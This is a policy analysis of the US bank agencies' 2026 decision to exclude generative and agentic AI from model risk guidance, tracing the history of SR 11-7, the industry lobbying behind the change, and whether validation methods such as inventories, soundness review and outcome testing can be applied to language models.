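# Why regulators exclude frontier AI from existing risk frameworks, and what follows

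## What it means to leave AI out of a risk framework

On 17 April 2026 the three US federal agencies that supervise banks jointly replaced their guidance on models, the statistical and financial calculations banks use to set loan terms, estimate losses and spot fraud. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Agentic AI plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction.

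Like the bank agencies, regulators of medical software and aircraft and lawmakers in the European Union have had to decide whether to bring new AI under the rules for comparable tools, write separate rules for it, or leave it out for now. Whether the bank agencies chose well depends largely on what a framework does for the tools it still covers and what other law applies to the tools it excludes.

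A risk framework is a standing set of rules or guidance on how firms should find, measure and control a kind of risk. Under a restaurant hygiene framework, for example, the kitchen lists the places where food can spoil, records the fridge temperature twice a day and throws out whatever got too warm, and an inspector occasionally reads the log. The framework for bank models works much like this. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and ranks them by how much depends on each. Someone independent of the builders validates a model by checking that it is soundly built and performs as intended. The bank then monitors the model in use, and an examiner, who inspects the bank on the regulator's behalf, may ask to see all of this.

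Most of the difficulties with excluding AI from a risk framework also appear in a simpler case. Suppose a town amends its hygiene code to exclude vacuum-pack cooking because the method is new and changing fast. A restaurant can still cook that way, and it is still responsible if it poisons a customer, but the code no longer gives it a temperature to log.

### Five ways to end up outside

AI can fall outside a framework by several routes, and they differ in who made the decision and how long it lasts.

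1. Express exclusion. The regulator names the technology and declares that the framework does not apply to it, as the US bank agencies did in April.

2. Narrowed definition. The regulator redraws the class of things that the framework covers, and some tools drop out without anyone naming them. The same bank guidance does this too. A "model" is now a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, which leaves out spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, takes the aim to be fewer systems under the guidance and more certainty for banks. The new wording may also drop k-means clustering, a common machine-learning method for sorting customers into groups, according to the consultancy CRA in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*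 (2026).

3. Postponed duty. The technology stays inside the framework and the obligation starts later. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, counts systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as "high-risk" and attaches duties such as documentation and human oversight. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for most of the Act's remaining provisions; CRA puts the new date for these high-risk duties at 2 December 2027.

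4. Waiver for named firms. The rule stands for everyone, and the regulator lets a particular applicant off it, usually on conditions. An aviation authority might let one operator fly a drone in a way that the general rules forbid. Other operators gain nothing until they apply themselves.

5. Silence because nobody foresaw the technology. The previous US guidance on bank models dates from 2011, years before banks had chatbots to worry about. It neither covered generative AI by name nor left it out.

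This section covers regulators leaving AI out deliberately, through exclusions, narrowed definitions, postponements and waivers. A framework that doesn't mention AI still matters as the starting point, because it leaves firms to decide for themselves whether it applies. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (Risk.net, 2026) reported that under the 2011 text, most banks classed Microsoft's office assistant Copilot and similar products as productivity tools rather than models, and so didn't validate them. At least two, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default. For most banks, then, the April exclusion settled the question in favour of what they were already doing, and didn't remove validation they had been carrying out.

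The routes can also overlap. A language model that drafts a letter does not obviously produce a "quantitative estimate", so a bank could have argued that it fell outside the new definition even if the agencies had never mentioned generative AI. The explicit exclusion makes that argument unnecessary, and it also covers generative systems that do produce numbers.

### What an exclusion from guidance changes

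The bank text is supervisory guidance, a regulator's statement of good practice, which is weaker than a rule. Five federal agencies explained the difference in a joint statement in 2018. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), later turned the statement into a regulation. The CFPB's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* repeats the central point that guidance, unlike a law or regulation, "does not have the force and effect of law". The Federal Reserve also made the statement a regulation in its own *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). *Use of supervisory guidance*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, describes the statement as "binding on the Board", so it binds the regulator itself.

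The April guidance goes further in the same direction. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Since banks don't have to follow the guidance, one could fairly ask what a technology loses or gains by being left out of it.

The best evidence that the guidance matters is how banks behaved. CRA describes the 2011 version as the industry's "operating manual" for fifteen years. Risk.net writes that it "required" banks to validate their models, which is legally wrong but roughly describes how banks treated it. Most banks also classified Copilot as something other than a model so that validation would not apply, which they would not have needed to do if the guidance had no influence on them. Guidance shapes what examiners ask, and banks staff whole departments to have the answers ready. It is less clear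 how much of that influence remains in the 2026 version, which promises no criticism.

A bank's general duties stay the same whatever the guidance covers. In a footnote to their promise, the agencies state that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Unsafe or unsound practice is the broad standard under which US supervisors can act against conduct that endangers a bank, whatever tool the bank used. Consumer law also applies regardless of the tool. A bank that turns down a borrower with help from a language model owes that borrower the same fair treatment, and the same reasons for the refusal, as if a clerk had done the work by hand. If the model gives a customer false information about a fee, the customer can complain or sue, and the bank cannot use the scope of the guidance as a defense.

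These duties still apply because they depend on what the bank does and whom it affects, so excluding a type of software from one document does not change them. American Banker's June 2026 opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this argument, noting that the regulations on what banks do with AI outputs have not changed. Right after the exclusion, the agencies add that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The OCC took the same position in November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises that position as being that the technology does not alter a bank's underlying legal obligations.

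But general duties give little practical guidance. Fair lending law forbids a bank to discriminate, but it does not specify how many test cases the bank's validation team should run on a chatbot, how often to repeat them after the supplier updates the model, or what error rate should stop a launch. General duties also tend to be enforced late, after someone has lost money or an examiner has found problems. It therefore helps to reserve the word "gap" for a use of AI for which no body has stated specific expectations. An exclusion can create a gap in this sense even if general duties still apply.

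### Developers, deployers and products

A rule also has to apply to someone, and a bank's AI usually involves several organisations. Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model, a software company builds a loan assistant on it, and a bank buys the assistant for its branches. The laboratory is a developer, and the bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The software company supplies the assistant as a product with an intended purpose, and product-safety law assesses risk based on that purpose.

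The EU's AI Act defines the roles of deployer and provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A provider supplies the system, and the term includes a firm that has someone else build a system and then puts its own name on it. A bank that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own brand is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

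US law has mostly regulated one role at a time. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful models, applies to the developers who train them, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the National Law Review, it addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the statute gives developers planning and reporting duties but doesn't make them liable for what happens downstream. It places no duties on a bank that only buys access to such a model, and it would not help a customer whom the bank's assistant wrongly refused a loan.

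The bank guidance, by contrast, addresses deployers and does not directly bind laboratories. For ordinary models it still affects suppliers indirectly, because the agencies consider it good practice for a bank to understand a supplier's model, including its design, development data and performance, even when the code is proprietary. This gives the bank a reason to press the supplier for answers. Excluding generative AI removes that reason in the market where suppliers are largest and banks know least about what they are buying. Some pressure remains, because the agencies' separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships still applies to suppliers in general.

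Calling AI "regulated" or "unregulated" is therefore nearly useless, because there can be strict rules for developers and none for deployers, or the reverse.

### Why the labels do not line up

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. Because a legal definition has to be measurable, SB 53 counts a foundation model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to do that many. Mayer Brown (2025) explains a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model each year,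 because a threshold that only the leading models exceed now may later cover the whole field.

Regulators with older frameworks rarely use the term "frontier". They write "generative", "agentic" or, in the EU, "general-purpose". Generative systems produce new content, and agentic systems take actions. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide variety of distinct tasks, and others can build it into their own systems. The leading frontier models fit all three terms, but none of the terms measures how capable a model is. They therefore also cover many systems that nobody would call frontier. For example, a small model that drafts emails on a laptop is as generative as the largest model in a data centre.

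The US bank agencies exclude generative and agentic AI without defining either term, which leaves some awkward cases. Suppose a bank asks a large language model to read a payment and return a number for how likely it is to be fraud. The guidance would cover a traditional model that produced the same quantitative estimate. On the plain wording, the language model is still excluded, because the agencies excluded a type of model rather than a type of use. CRA also points out that agents often have traditional models embedded in them, so the framework could cover a credit score but not the agent that acts on it.

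Even the meaning of "agent" varies between documents. CRA describes an agentic system as one that plans and carries out several steps while keeping track of context. The OCC (2026), in its framework for examiners, refers to "a simple rules-based agent", which need not plan anything. The OCC reasonably argues that such an agent, with authority to start transactions, could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. If that is right, neither "frontier" nor "generative" is a very good guide to which systems in a bank most need watching.

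On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. So the OCC's November framework, which the agency announced in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), is about the AI that banks use today, not the machines far beyond human ability that "superintelligence" often means.

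### Two claims in dispute

Defenders of exclusions say the old frameworks do not fit. Banks have traditionally validated a model by examining whether its theory is sound and then comparing its past outputs with what happened. A language model has no compact theory to examine and may answer the same question differently each time. "You cannot validate a foundation model," an AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net. CRA argues, more mildly, that telling banks "the same principles apply" would be of little practical help because these systems are so new.

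Critics say exclusions leave gaps. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, complains that bankers must work out the risks of AI, especially agents, on their own. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, disputes the claim that AI does not fit existing frameworks. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools.

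The two claims support opposite policies, but they could both be true. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, grants that foundation models are "difficult to validate in the traditional sense" but still wants banks to put them through validation, so that false answers and opacity are found there. For someone with that view, a bad fit is a reason to change the tests. Both claims could also be false, if the old tests work tolerably well and general duties cover most of the harm.

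The agencies give a somewhat different reason, that the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a statement about timing, and a technology's age doesn't determine whether it fits an existing framework. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC says the three regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. This sounds more like a delay than a judgment that the work can't be done. A regulator that is delaying owes the public a different kind of evidence: some account of what it is waiting to learn and what may go wrong in the meantime.

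## How US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI in April 2026

The guidance that the agencies replaced in April was issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC on 4 April 2011 and is known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Fed's supervisory letter. The OCC had published advice on models in 2000, mostly about validation. By 2011, the two agencies wrote, banks were applying models to more complex products and using them to measure risk across the firm, partly because of new rules on capital, the cushion a bank holds against losses. The agencies therefore widened their advice to cover how a bank builds a model, who uses it and what the board should oversee. They explained that a model can do harm because it contains errors or because somebody uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

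Their definition of a model was also broad, covering any quantitative method that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based on judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. More qualitative tools fell outside the guidance, but the regulators asked banks in a footnote to put those tools through "a rigorous control process". The FDIC adopted the text in 2017.

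The Fed regarded its SR 11-7 letter as non-binding. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and gives legal opinions, whether the letter was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress before it can take effect. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), GAO concluded that the letter was a rule and noted that the Fed had never sent it to Congress. The letter qualified despite being non-binding because the act also covers policy statements and guidelines. GAO also found that the letter had a "substantial impact" on banks, since it could lead them to change their internal operations.

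The 1996 act defines "rule" broadly enough to include documents that no one can enforce, so this did not turn SR 11-7 into law. But it is an official finding, from outside the banking agencies, that guidance of this kind changes what banks do. By the same reasoning, the 2026 text is probably a rule too, whatever disclaimers it carries.

### From credit scores to chatbots

The 2011 text does not mention AI, but its definition of a model easily covers some AI. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A program trained on past loans to estimate the probability that a new borrower will default, for example, counts as a model because it is a quantitative method with a quantitative output.

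In March 2021, five federal agencies asked banks and the public how lenders were using AI (Federal Register, *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Bank Policy Institute (2021), a trade group for large banks, replied in June that banks were already subject to "comprehensive regulatory requirements that can be applied to AI".

The OCC took a similar position that August, in a handbook on how its examiners should review model risk. It listed fraud detection, credit underwriting, trading algorithms and chatbots among banks' uses of AI. "Some AI may meet the definition of a model," it wrote, though it acknowledged that AI's outputs are not always quantitative. It said a bank's controls should match the risk of the function that the AI supported, however the bank classified the AI. Bisanz reports in *Supervisory Expectations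 for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC* that in May 2022 the agency identified which parts of its existing risk guidance were relevant to machine learning.

By then an examiner using the handbook could reasonably ask how a bank controlled its chatbot, even though a chatbot hardly produces quantitative estimates. The definition of a model had not changed since 2011, but the set of tools that examiners might discuss under model risk had grown.

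### The April text, clause by clause

The replacement, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is about a dozen pages long. It mentions generative and agentic AI only in a single footnote to the definition of a model.

In the definition of a model, the agencies added the word "complex" and removed the reference to "mathematical" theories and the words "techniques, and assumptions". They also dropped the old list of possible uses for a model, such as informing business decisions or measuring compliance with a bank's internal limits. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that this list and the old definition together could be read to cover a wide range of quantitative tools.

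The agencies do not explain why a technology that is new and changing fast should be out of scope. Novelty by itself was not a reason to exclude a model, because both the 2011 guidance and the 2026 guidance have ways to handle a model that a bank cannot yet test properly. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that could not validate a model before using it was supposed to document that, tell the people relying on the model, and add other controls to compensate. The agencies wrote that this applied particularly to new models. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank may still start using a model before it finishes validation if it limits the use or monitors the results more closely.

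The speed of change is perhaps the stronger part of the argument. The agencies took fifteen years to revise their last text, and instructions for testing a chatbot might be out of date within a year. That is a decent reason not to write detailed instructions, but a weaker reason to withhold general principles, which make up nearly all of the April text.

The guidance leaves excluded tools to a bank's own risk management. This wording is softer than the 2011 footnote it replaced, which called for a "rigorous control process", and the agencies do not indicate what good practice would look like.

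On the same day, the OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook, which advised that controls should match the risk of the function, regardless of how a bank labels its AI. That advice would have been useful for the tools the agencies were now excluding. The OCC rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring too, and all three agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on models banks use to combat money laundering.

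**The $30 billion threshold.** The agencies expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may fall within it if its use of models is unusually widespread or complex, or if it does business outside ordinary community banking. The Fed and the OCC set no size threshold in 2011, and the FDIC used $1 billion when it joined. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the new figure comes from the OCC's organisation chart, where banks below $30 billion count as community banks. A $10 billion lender with an ordinary machine-learning credit model will usually be outside the guidance because of its size, not its software.

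In April the agencies promised that non-compliance alone will not bring supervisory criticism. Their 2011 text referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations" and never acknowledged that it was non-binding. The agencies did acknowledge this in the 2021 statement on money laundering, but the April promise goes further.

Because of this promise, excluding generative AI makes less difference than it would have under the 2011 text. If an examiner in 2019 had told a bank that its new model lacked a proper validation report, the bank would probably have produced one, whatever the lawyers thought about binding force. Under the April text, a bank can decline to follow the guidance even for a credit model that is squarely in scope, provided that it stays within the law and runs itself safely. The exclusion therefore does not lift a heavy obligation from generative AI, but it does leave banks to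 come up with their own description of good practice instead of working from the one in the guidance.

The promise to issue a request for information appears only in the OCC's bulletin and a news release of the same day, not in the guidance. The OCC (2026) wrote in the release that the request would come "in the near future" and would cover model risk generally as well as AI, so the agencies could in principle revisit the whole text and not just the footnote.

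So the agencies planned to ask for views on AI after they had settled the scope. They issued the final April text without taking public comment, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, and they had taken none in 2011 either. The Fed did invite banks to send feedback through its website.

### Which AI stays in scope

The last sentence of the footnote applies the principles to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models", so a good deal of AI is still covered. Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, points out that machine-learning methods that produce quantitative estimates are still models. Systems that score loan applicants, flag suspicious card payments or forecast mortgage losses should all be covered if they are complex enough and the bank is big enough.

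For these models the agencies also loosened what they describe as good practice:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| The board | Approves the policy and reviews it annually | No specific duties, only clear roles and accountability |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on their pay | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
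| Suppliers' models | Obtain evidence of how the supplier built the model, validate it, plan for losing the supplier | Understand the model, monitor it, compare its results with what happened |
| Models that matter little | A simpler approach may do | Identify them and watch for signs that they have come to matter |

In the 2026 text, a model's importance depends on its purpose and its "exposure", meaning how much of the business relies on its output. A machine-learning model that approves mortgages scores high on both. One that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on a Friday scores low, and the bank may do little more than list it and check it occasionally. This is a sensible way to sort models, and it doesn't depend on how new they are. The agencies could have sorted generative AI the same way, with a drafting assistant near the bottom and a system that decides on loans near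 the top, but they chose to exclude the whole class.

### Bowman's account

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, gave a fuller explanation on 27 April, ten days after the guidance came out. She was speaking to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal financial regulators. In the speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), published on 1 May, she said supervisors had over time expanded the old guidance "beyond its original purpose to apply it in unintended ways". She said new technologies like AI might need a different approach, and she expected banks' other risk-management practices to support generative and agentic AI "in ways that will encourage ongoing innovation".

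Bowman's history is half right, as far as the documents show. The OCC (2011) announced the old guidance as a statement for banks that use quantitative models "in any aspect of their business". Its intended scope was therefore very broad in terms of how banks used their models, and an examiner who applied SR 11-7 to a machine-learning credit model was using it as intended. But SR 11-7 covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, so an examiner who demanded full validation of an office assistant that summarises emails would have struggled to identify such an estimate. Bowman gave no examples, so one can't tell how often this happened or which tools she had in mind.

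She also described the April footnote as a change to "clarify" that the guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI. That word suggests the guidance never properly applied to them. The OCC's 2021 handbook had left the question open, and some banks had been validating such tools by default.

In the same speech, Bowman described what remains in scope as "traditional models and basic AI applications", which is narrower than the footnote. A large neural network that detects fraud is neither traditional nor basic, but it stays in scope under the footnote because it is neither generative nor agentic. Bowman also asked, "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?", which implies that she had not ruled out applying some of them. Her remarks carry the usual notice that the views are her own, but the agencies seem to have excluded these systems before deciding what to do with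 them.

### What the banks had asked for

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on federal rules that hold back AI. Three banking trade groups replied, and the Bank Policy Institute and the Consumer Bankers Association disagreed on model risk guidance.

The Bank Policy Institute wanted the guidance narrowed. It argued that the 2011 framework was made for deterministic models, which return the same answer every time, in calculations of capital and liquidity. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025), the institute's letter said that applying the framework to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months. Such delays can leave banks exposed, since one of the institute's examples was software that defends them against deepfake scams. But the nine-month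 figure is a maximum reported by an interested party, and it doesn't show the typical delay or how much of the wait was due to examiners rather than the bank's own queue.

The institute's account of the history is also too simple. The 2011 text listed lending decisions, the management of clients' assets and business strategy among the uses of models, not only capital and liquidity. The institute had also told the same regulators in 2021 that existing requirements could be applied to AI. It might fairly reply that AI in 2021 was mostly machine learning that produced numerical outputs, and that large language models were a different kind of system.

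In 2025 the institute requested less than the agencies later did. It wanted productivity assistants, natural-language search and cybersecurity monitoring exempted from automatic coverage, and low-risk models exempted from heavy independent validation. *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* summarises the letter as recommending "adaptive controls" for generative and agentic AI. PYMNTS reports that the institute also held up the "technology-neutral" approach of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as a model, whereas the agencies' exclusion names two kinds of technology.

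On another occasion the institute had gone further and called for the repeal of SR 11-7. Senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, in the trade publication Risk.net. They wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. They may have had their own departments' budgets in mind, but they also knew best how the guidance worked from day to day.

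The American Bankers Association sent recommendations specific to banks and pointed out that its members already had to meet extensive compliance requirements, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025).

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, defended the old guidance in its letter. It believed that the principles of the model guidance "should apply to banks' adoption of AI" and still gave banks an effective foundation. It wanted clarification and opposed a comprehensive overhaul. It also wanted the same principles to apply to nonbank lenders, partly to increase public trust in AI in finance.

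The Consumer Bankers Association complained about how examiners used the guidance. It said they applied it inconsistently, sometimes raised concerns about paperwork where no harm was likely, and expected independent review of models that posed hardly any risk. It also said that small and mid-sized banks struggled to get the required information from large AI suppliers. The association asked the agencies to confirm that certain forms of AI are not "models", and in a footnote it doubted whether generated text or images could count as "quantitative estimates". But this was one of several clarifications it requested, alongside new statements specific to AI. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI but have not yet issued a statement on how to manage it.

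Much of what the associations disliked came from examiners treating guidance as binding. The promise not to criticise non-compliance addresses that complaint for every model, including generative ones. If it works as written, it would have removed much of the pressure behind the nine-month delays without any exclusion. The best argument for the exclusion is that banks build their internal policies around the guidance whether or not anyone enforces it, so their own validators would have kept demanding reports for every chatbot until the agencies explicitly told them they did not have to.

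### Reasons given and motives inferred

The agencies have publicly given several reasons. The footnote cites novelty and speed of change. The Fed's cover letter cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and the OCC's news release adds a wish to "reduce unnecessary burden", but both are about the guidance as a whole, not the AI footnote in particular. Bowman adds overreach by supervisors and room for innovation. These reasons can all be true, but overreach would justify restraining examiners and novelty would justify waiting, while only the wish to encourage adoption would justify leaving the matter alone permanently.

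Lobbying by the banks probably helps to explain why the agencies reopened the guidance. The new version came out less than six months after the letters, and the agencies openly credit industry feedback. Lobbying explains the wording of the footnote less well, because the industry was split and, on generative AI, the agencies went beyond what the Bank Policy Institute had requested in October.

Another event that April could suggest the opposite, that officials were alarmed. On 7 April, ten days before the guidance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice to discuss Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had said that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s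 New AI* (2026). Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and described it as a briefing on cyber risks.

Within two weeks, federal officials had treated a frontier model as an urgent danger to banks and had left generative AI out of the banks' main guidance on models. These actions are less inconsistent than they seem, because they addressed different risks. The meeting was about criminals using such a model to attack a bank's systems, while model risk guidance is about a bank relying on a wrong answer from its own model. Validating a bank's chatbots would not have prevented such an attack. There is also no sign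 that the meeting influenced the footnote, and Bowman discussed both in the same speech without connecting them. But the meeting does show that officials could move quickly on frontier AI when they thought the risk was pressing, which makes it harder to argue that the technology was too new for them to say anything about it.

An opinion piece in American Banker interprets the April text more charitably. It argues that testing a model before launch is "nearly impossible" when the supplier keeps updating it and its users keep finding new purposes for it, and that the text's flexibility is an honest admission of this. Some officials may well agree, but neither the agencies nor Bowman has claimed that the usual tests fail on a language model. The agencies called the technology novel and fast-moving, and Bowman suggested only that it may need a different approach.

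## Whether the tests for bank models work on language models and agents

The June opinion piece in American Banker treats validation before launch as close to impossible for generative AI. That may be true of only some tests. Banks manage model risk in several ways, and one of them could fail on a language model while the others still work.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC named three core elements of validation: evaluating whether the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it while in use. They also wanted an inventory of models, challenge from people independent of the builders, and checks on models bought from vendors. The April text keeps all six in looser wording.

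A credit scorecard gives a loan applicant points for facts such as income and missed payments, and turns the total into a probability of default. Scorecards are a good comparison because validators have long experience with them, so it is fairly easy to see what changes when a language model replaces one.

### The inventory

A scorecard has one entry in a bank's inventory. Under the 2011 text, the entry should give the scorecard's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, the date of its last update and how long its validation should last.

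An examiner would learn much less from the name of a language model, because the same model may summarise complaints in one department and draft credit memos in another. But the 2011 text already told banks to list separately any variation of a model that needs its own validation. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), former OCC Acting Comptroller Mike Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose much the same for agents. Under their draft scheme, a bank records each deployed agent's model version, tools, access rights and accountable owner.

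Agents are harder to inventory than scorecards. According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), several of the usual entries are no longer fixed. For example, an employee can change an agent's purpose by editing its standing instructions, without changing the model. The number of agents is also a problem. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building them on its internal platform, too many for a central team to interview. They propose that the bank set limits in the platform's software on what any agent there can do, and have the platform produce most of the records automatically.

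Banks have faced a milder version of this problem with spreadsheets that staff built for their own use, which the 2011 text warned were "particularly prone to model risk." The inventory requirement can therefore still work, but a bank with thousands of agents will need software to keep the inventory current. The bank needs the inventory even more if its agents change as much as the critics believe.

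### Conceptual soundness

A validator checks the design of a scorecard by reading the builder's file and asking why each variable is there. More missed payments should raise the predicted risk, and if they lower it, something is wrong. The validator also checks whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own, and changes the inputs slightly to see whether the score changes by a reasonable amount.

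Much of this has no counterpart in a language model, which has billions of parameters and no list of variables. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of training data on that scale. They say a bank can still review several things under this heading, including why it chose the model over others, how it wrote the prompt, which settings it uses, and whether the outputs treat some groups worse. They work through the elements of validation in the 2011 guidance and add the tests that generative AI needs, but report no results from running the tests. The paper is good evidence that a large bank's staff could fit the technology under the old headings, but it doesn't yet show that the tests catch bad systems.

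Changing the inputs slightly does work as a test of a language model, and it has been tried. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, gave a model an easy lending task. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt included the rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. This borrower's payments are 40% of income, so the right answer is medium. They asked the question in five wordings, at three settings of "temperature" (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words), with 100 runs each.

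The answers depended strongly on the wording. The errors put the borrower in the high-risk class, and asking the model to review the debt ratio did not fix them and sometimes made things worse. Under the 2011 text, big changes in output after small changes in input are a sign of an unstable model. By that standard the old test worked, because it found an unstable set-up before the set-up was used on any borrower. The model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, so the errors don't show how often the best models would fail.

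They also found that the score depends on how the answers are marked. With one of the wordings, some answers began with "High risk", went through the arithmetic and then changed the class to medium. Every answer to that wording was right when read to the end, but a loan system that kept only the first line would have stored the wrong class for those answers. A validator therefore has to test the software that reads the answer as well as the model that writes it.

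Repeated runs can also show whether a detail that ought to be irrelevant changes the answers. The researchers compare two sets of answers by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in each answer's share:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have identical shares and 1 if they have no answer in common. One harmless test question asked for the best music album ever, with 50 runs per condition. At the lowest temperature, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10%. When the prompt added that the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%, a distance of 0.54. A bank could use the same test to check whether a customer's nationality changes a loan assistant's answers, and a distance of 0.54 there would be alarming.

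The review of theory, then, is the test that fails. Nobody can explain from a language model's construction why it classed a borrower as high risk, as a validator can with a scorecard. But in April the Federal Reserve and the other agencies had already relaxed this requirement for the models they kept in scope. They wrote that evaluating theory may matter for some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A validator could apply that guidance to a language model as written, so it is odd that the same document excludes language models.

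### Outcomes analysis

The next two examples are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose a scorecard predicts that 3% of a bank's new loans will default. The bank makes 10,000 of them, so the prediction implies 300 defaults, but 450 (4.5%) default. If each loan defaults independently with a probability of 3%, the standard error, or typical size of a chance deviation, is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17 loans. The gap of 150 is about nine standard errors, which is too large to be luck. Real defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the true standard error is larger. But it would have to be more than four times larger for the gap to be only two standard errors. The validator can be confident that the scorecard is wrong for these loans, and somebody has to find out why.

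The test is this clear-cut because the prediction is a number and each loan eventually either defaults or doesn't. When a chatbot explains an overdraft fee, there is no such outcome to check the explanation against. Somebody has to grade it, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues say this takes either carefully designed measures or expensive human annotation.

Suppose a bank tests a customer-service agent on 3,000 conversations and the markers find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 3,000 conversations without an error is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the bank cannot rule out with 95% confidence. That rate is very close to 3 divided by the number of tests, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

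A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 errors in a million conversations. To lower the bound to ten errors in a million, the bank would need 300,000 tests without an error. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the graders catch every error. The bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so it no longer applies once the vendor changes the model.

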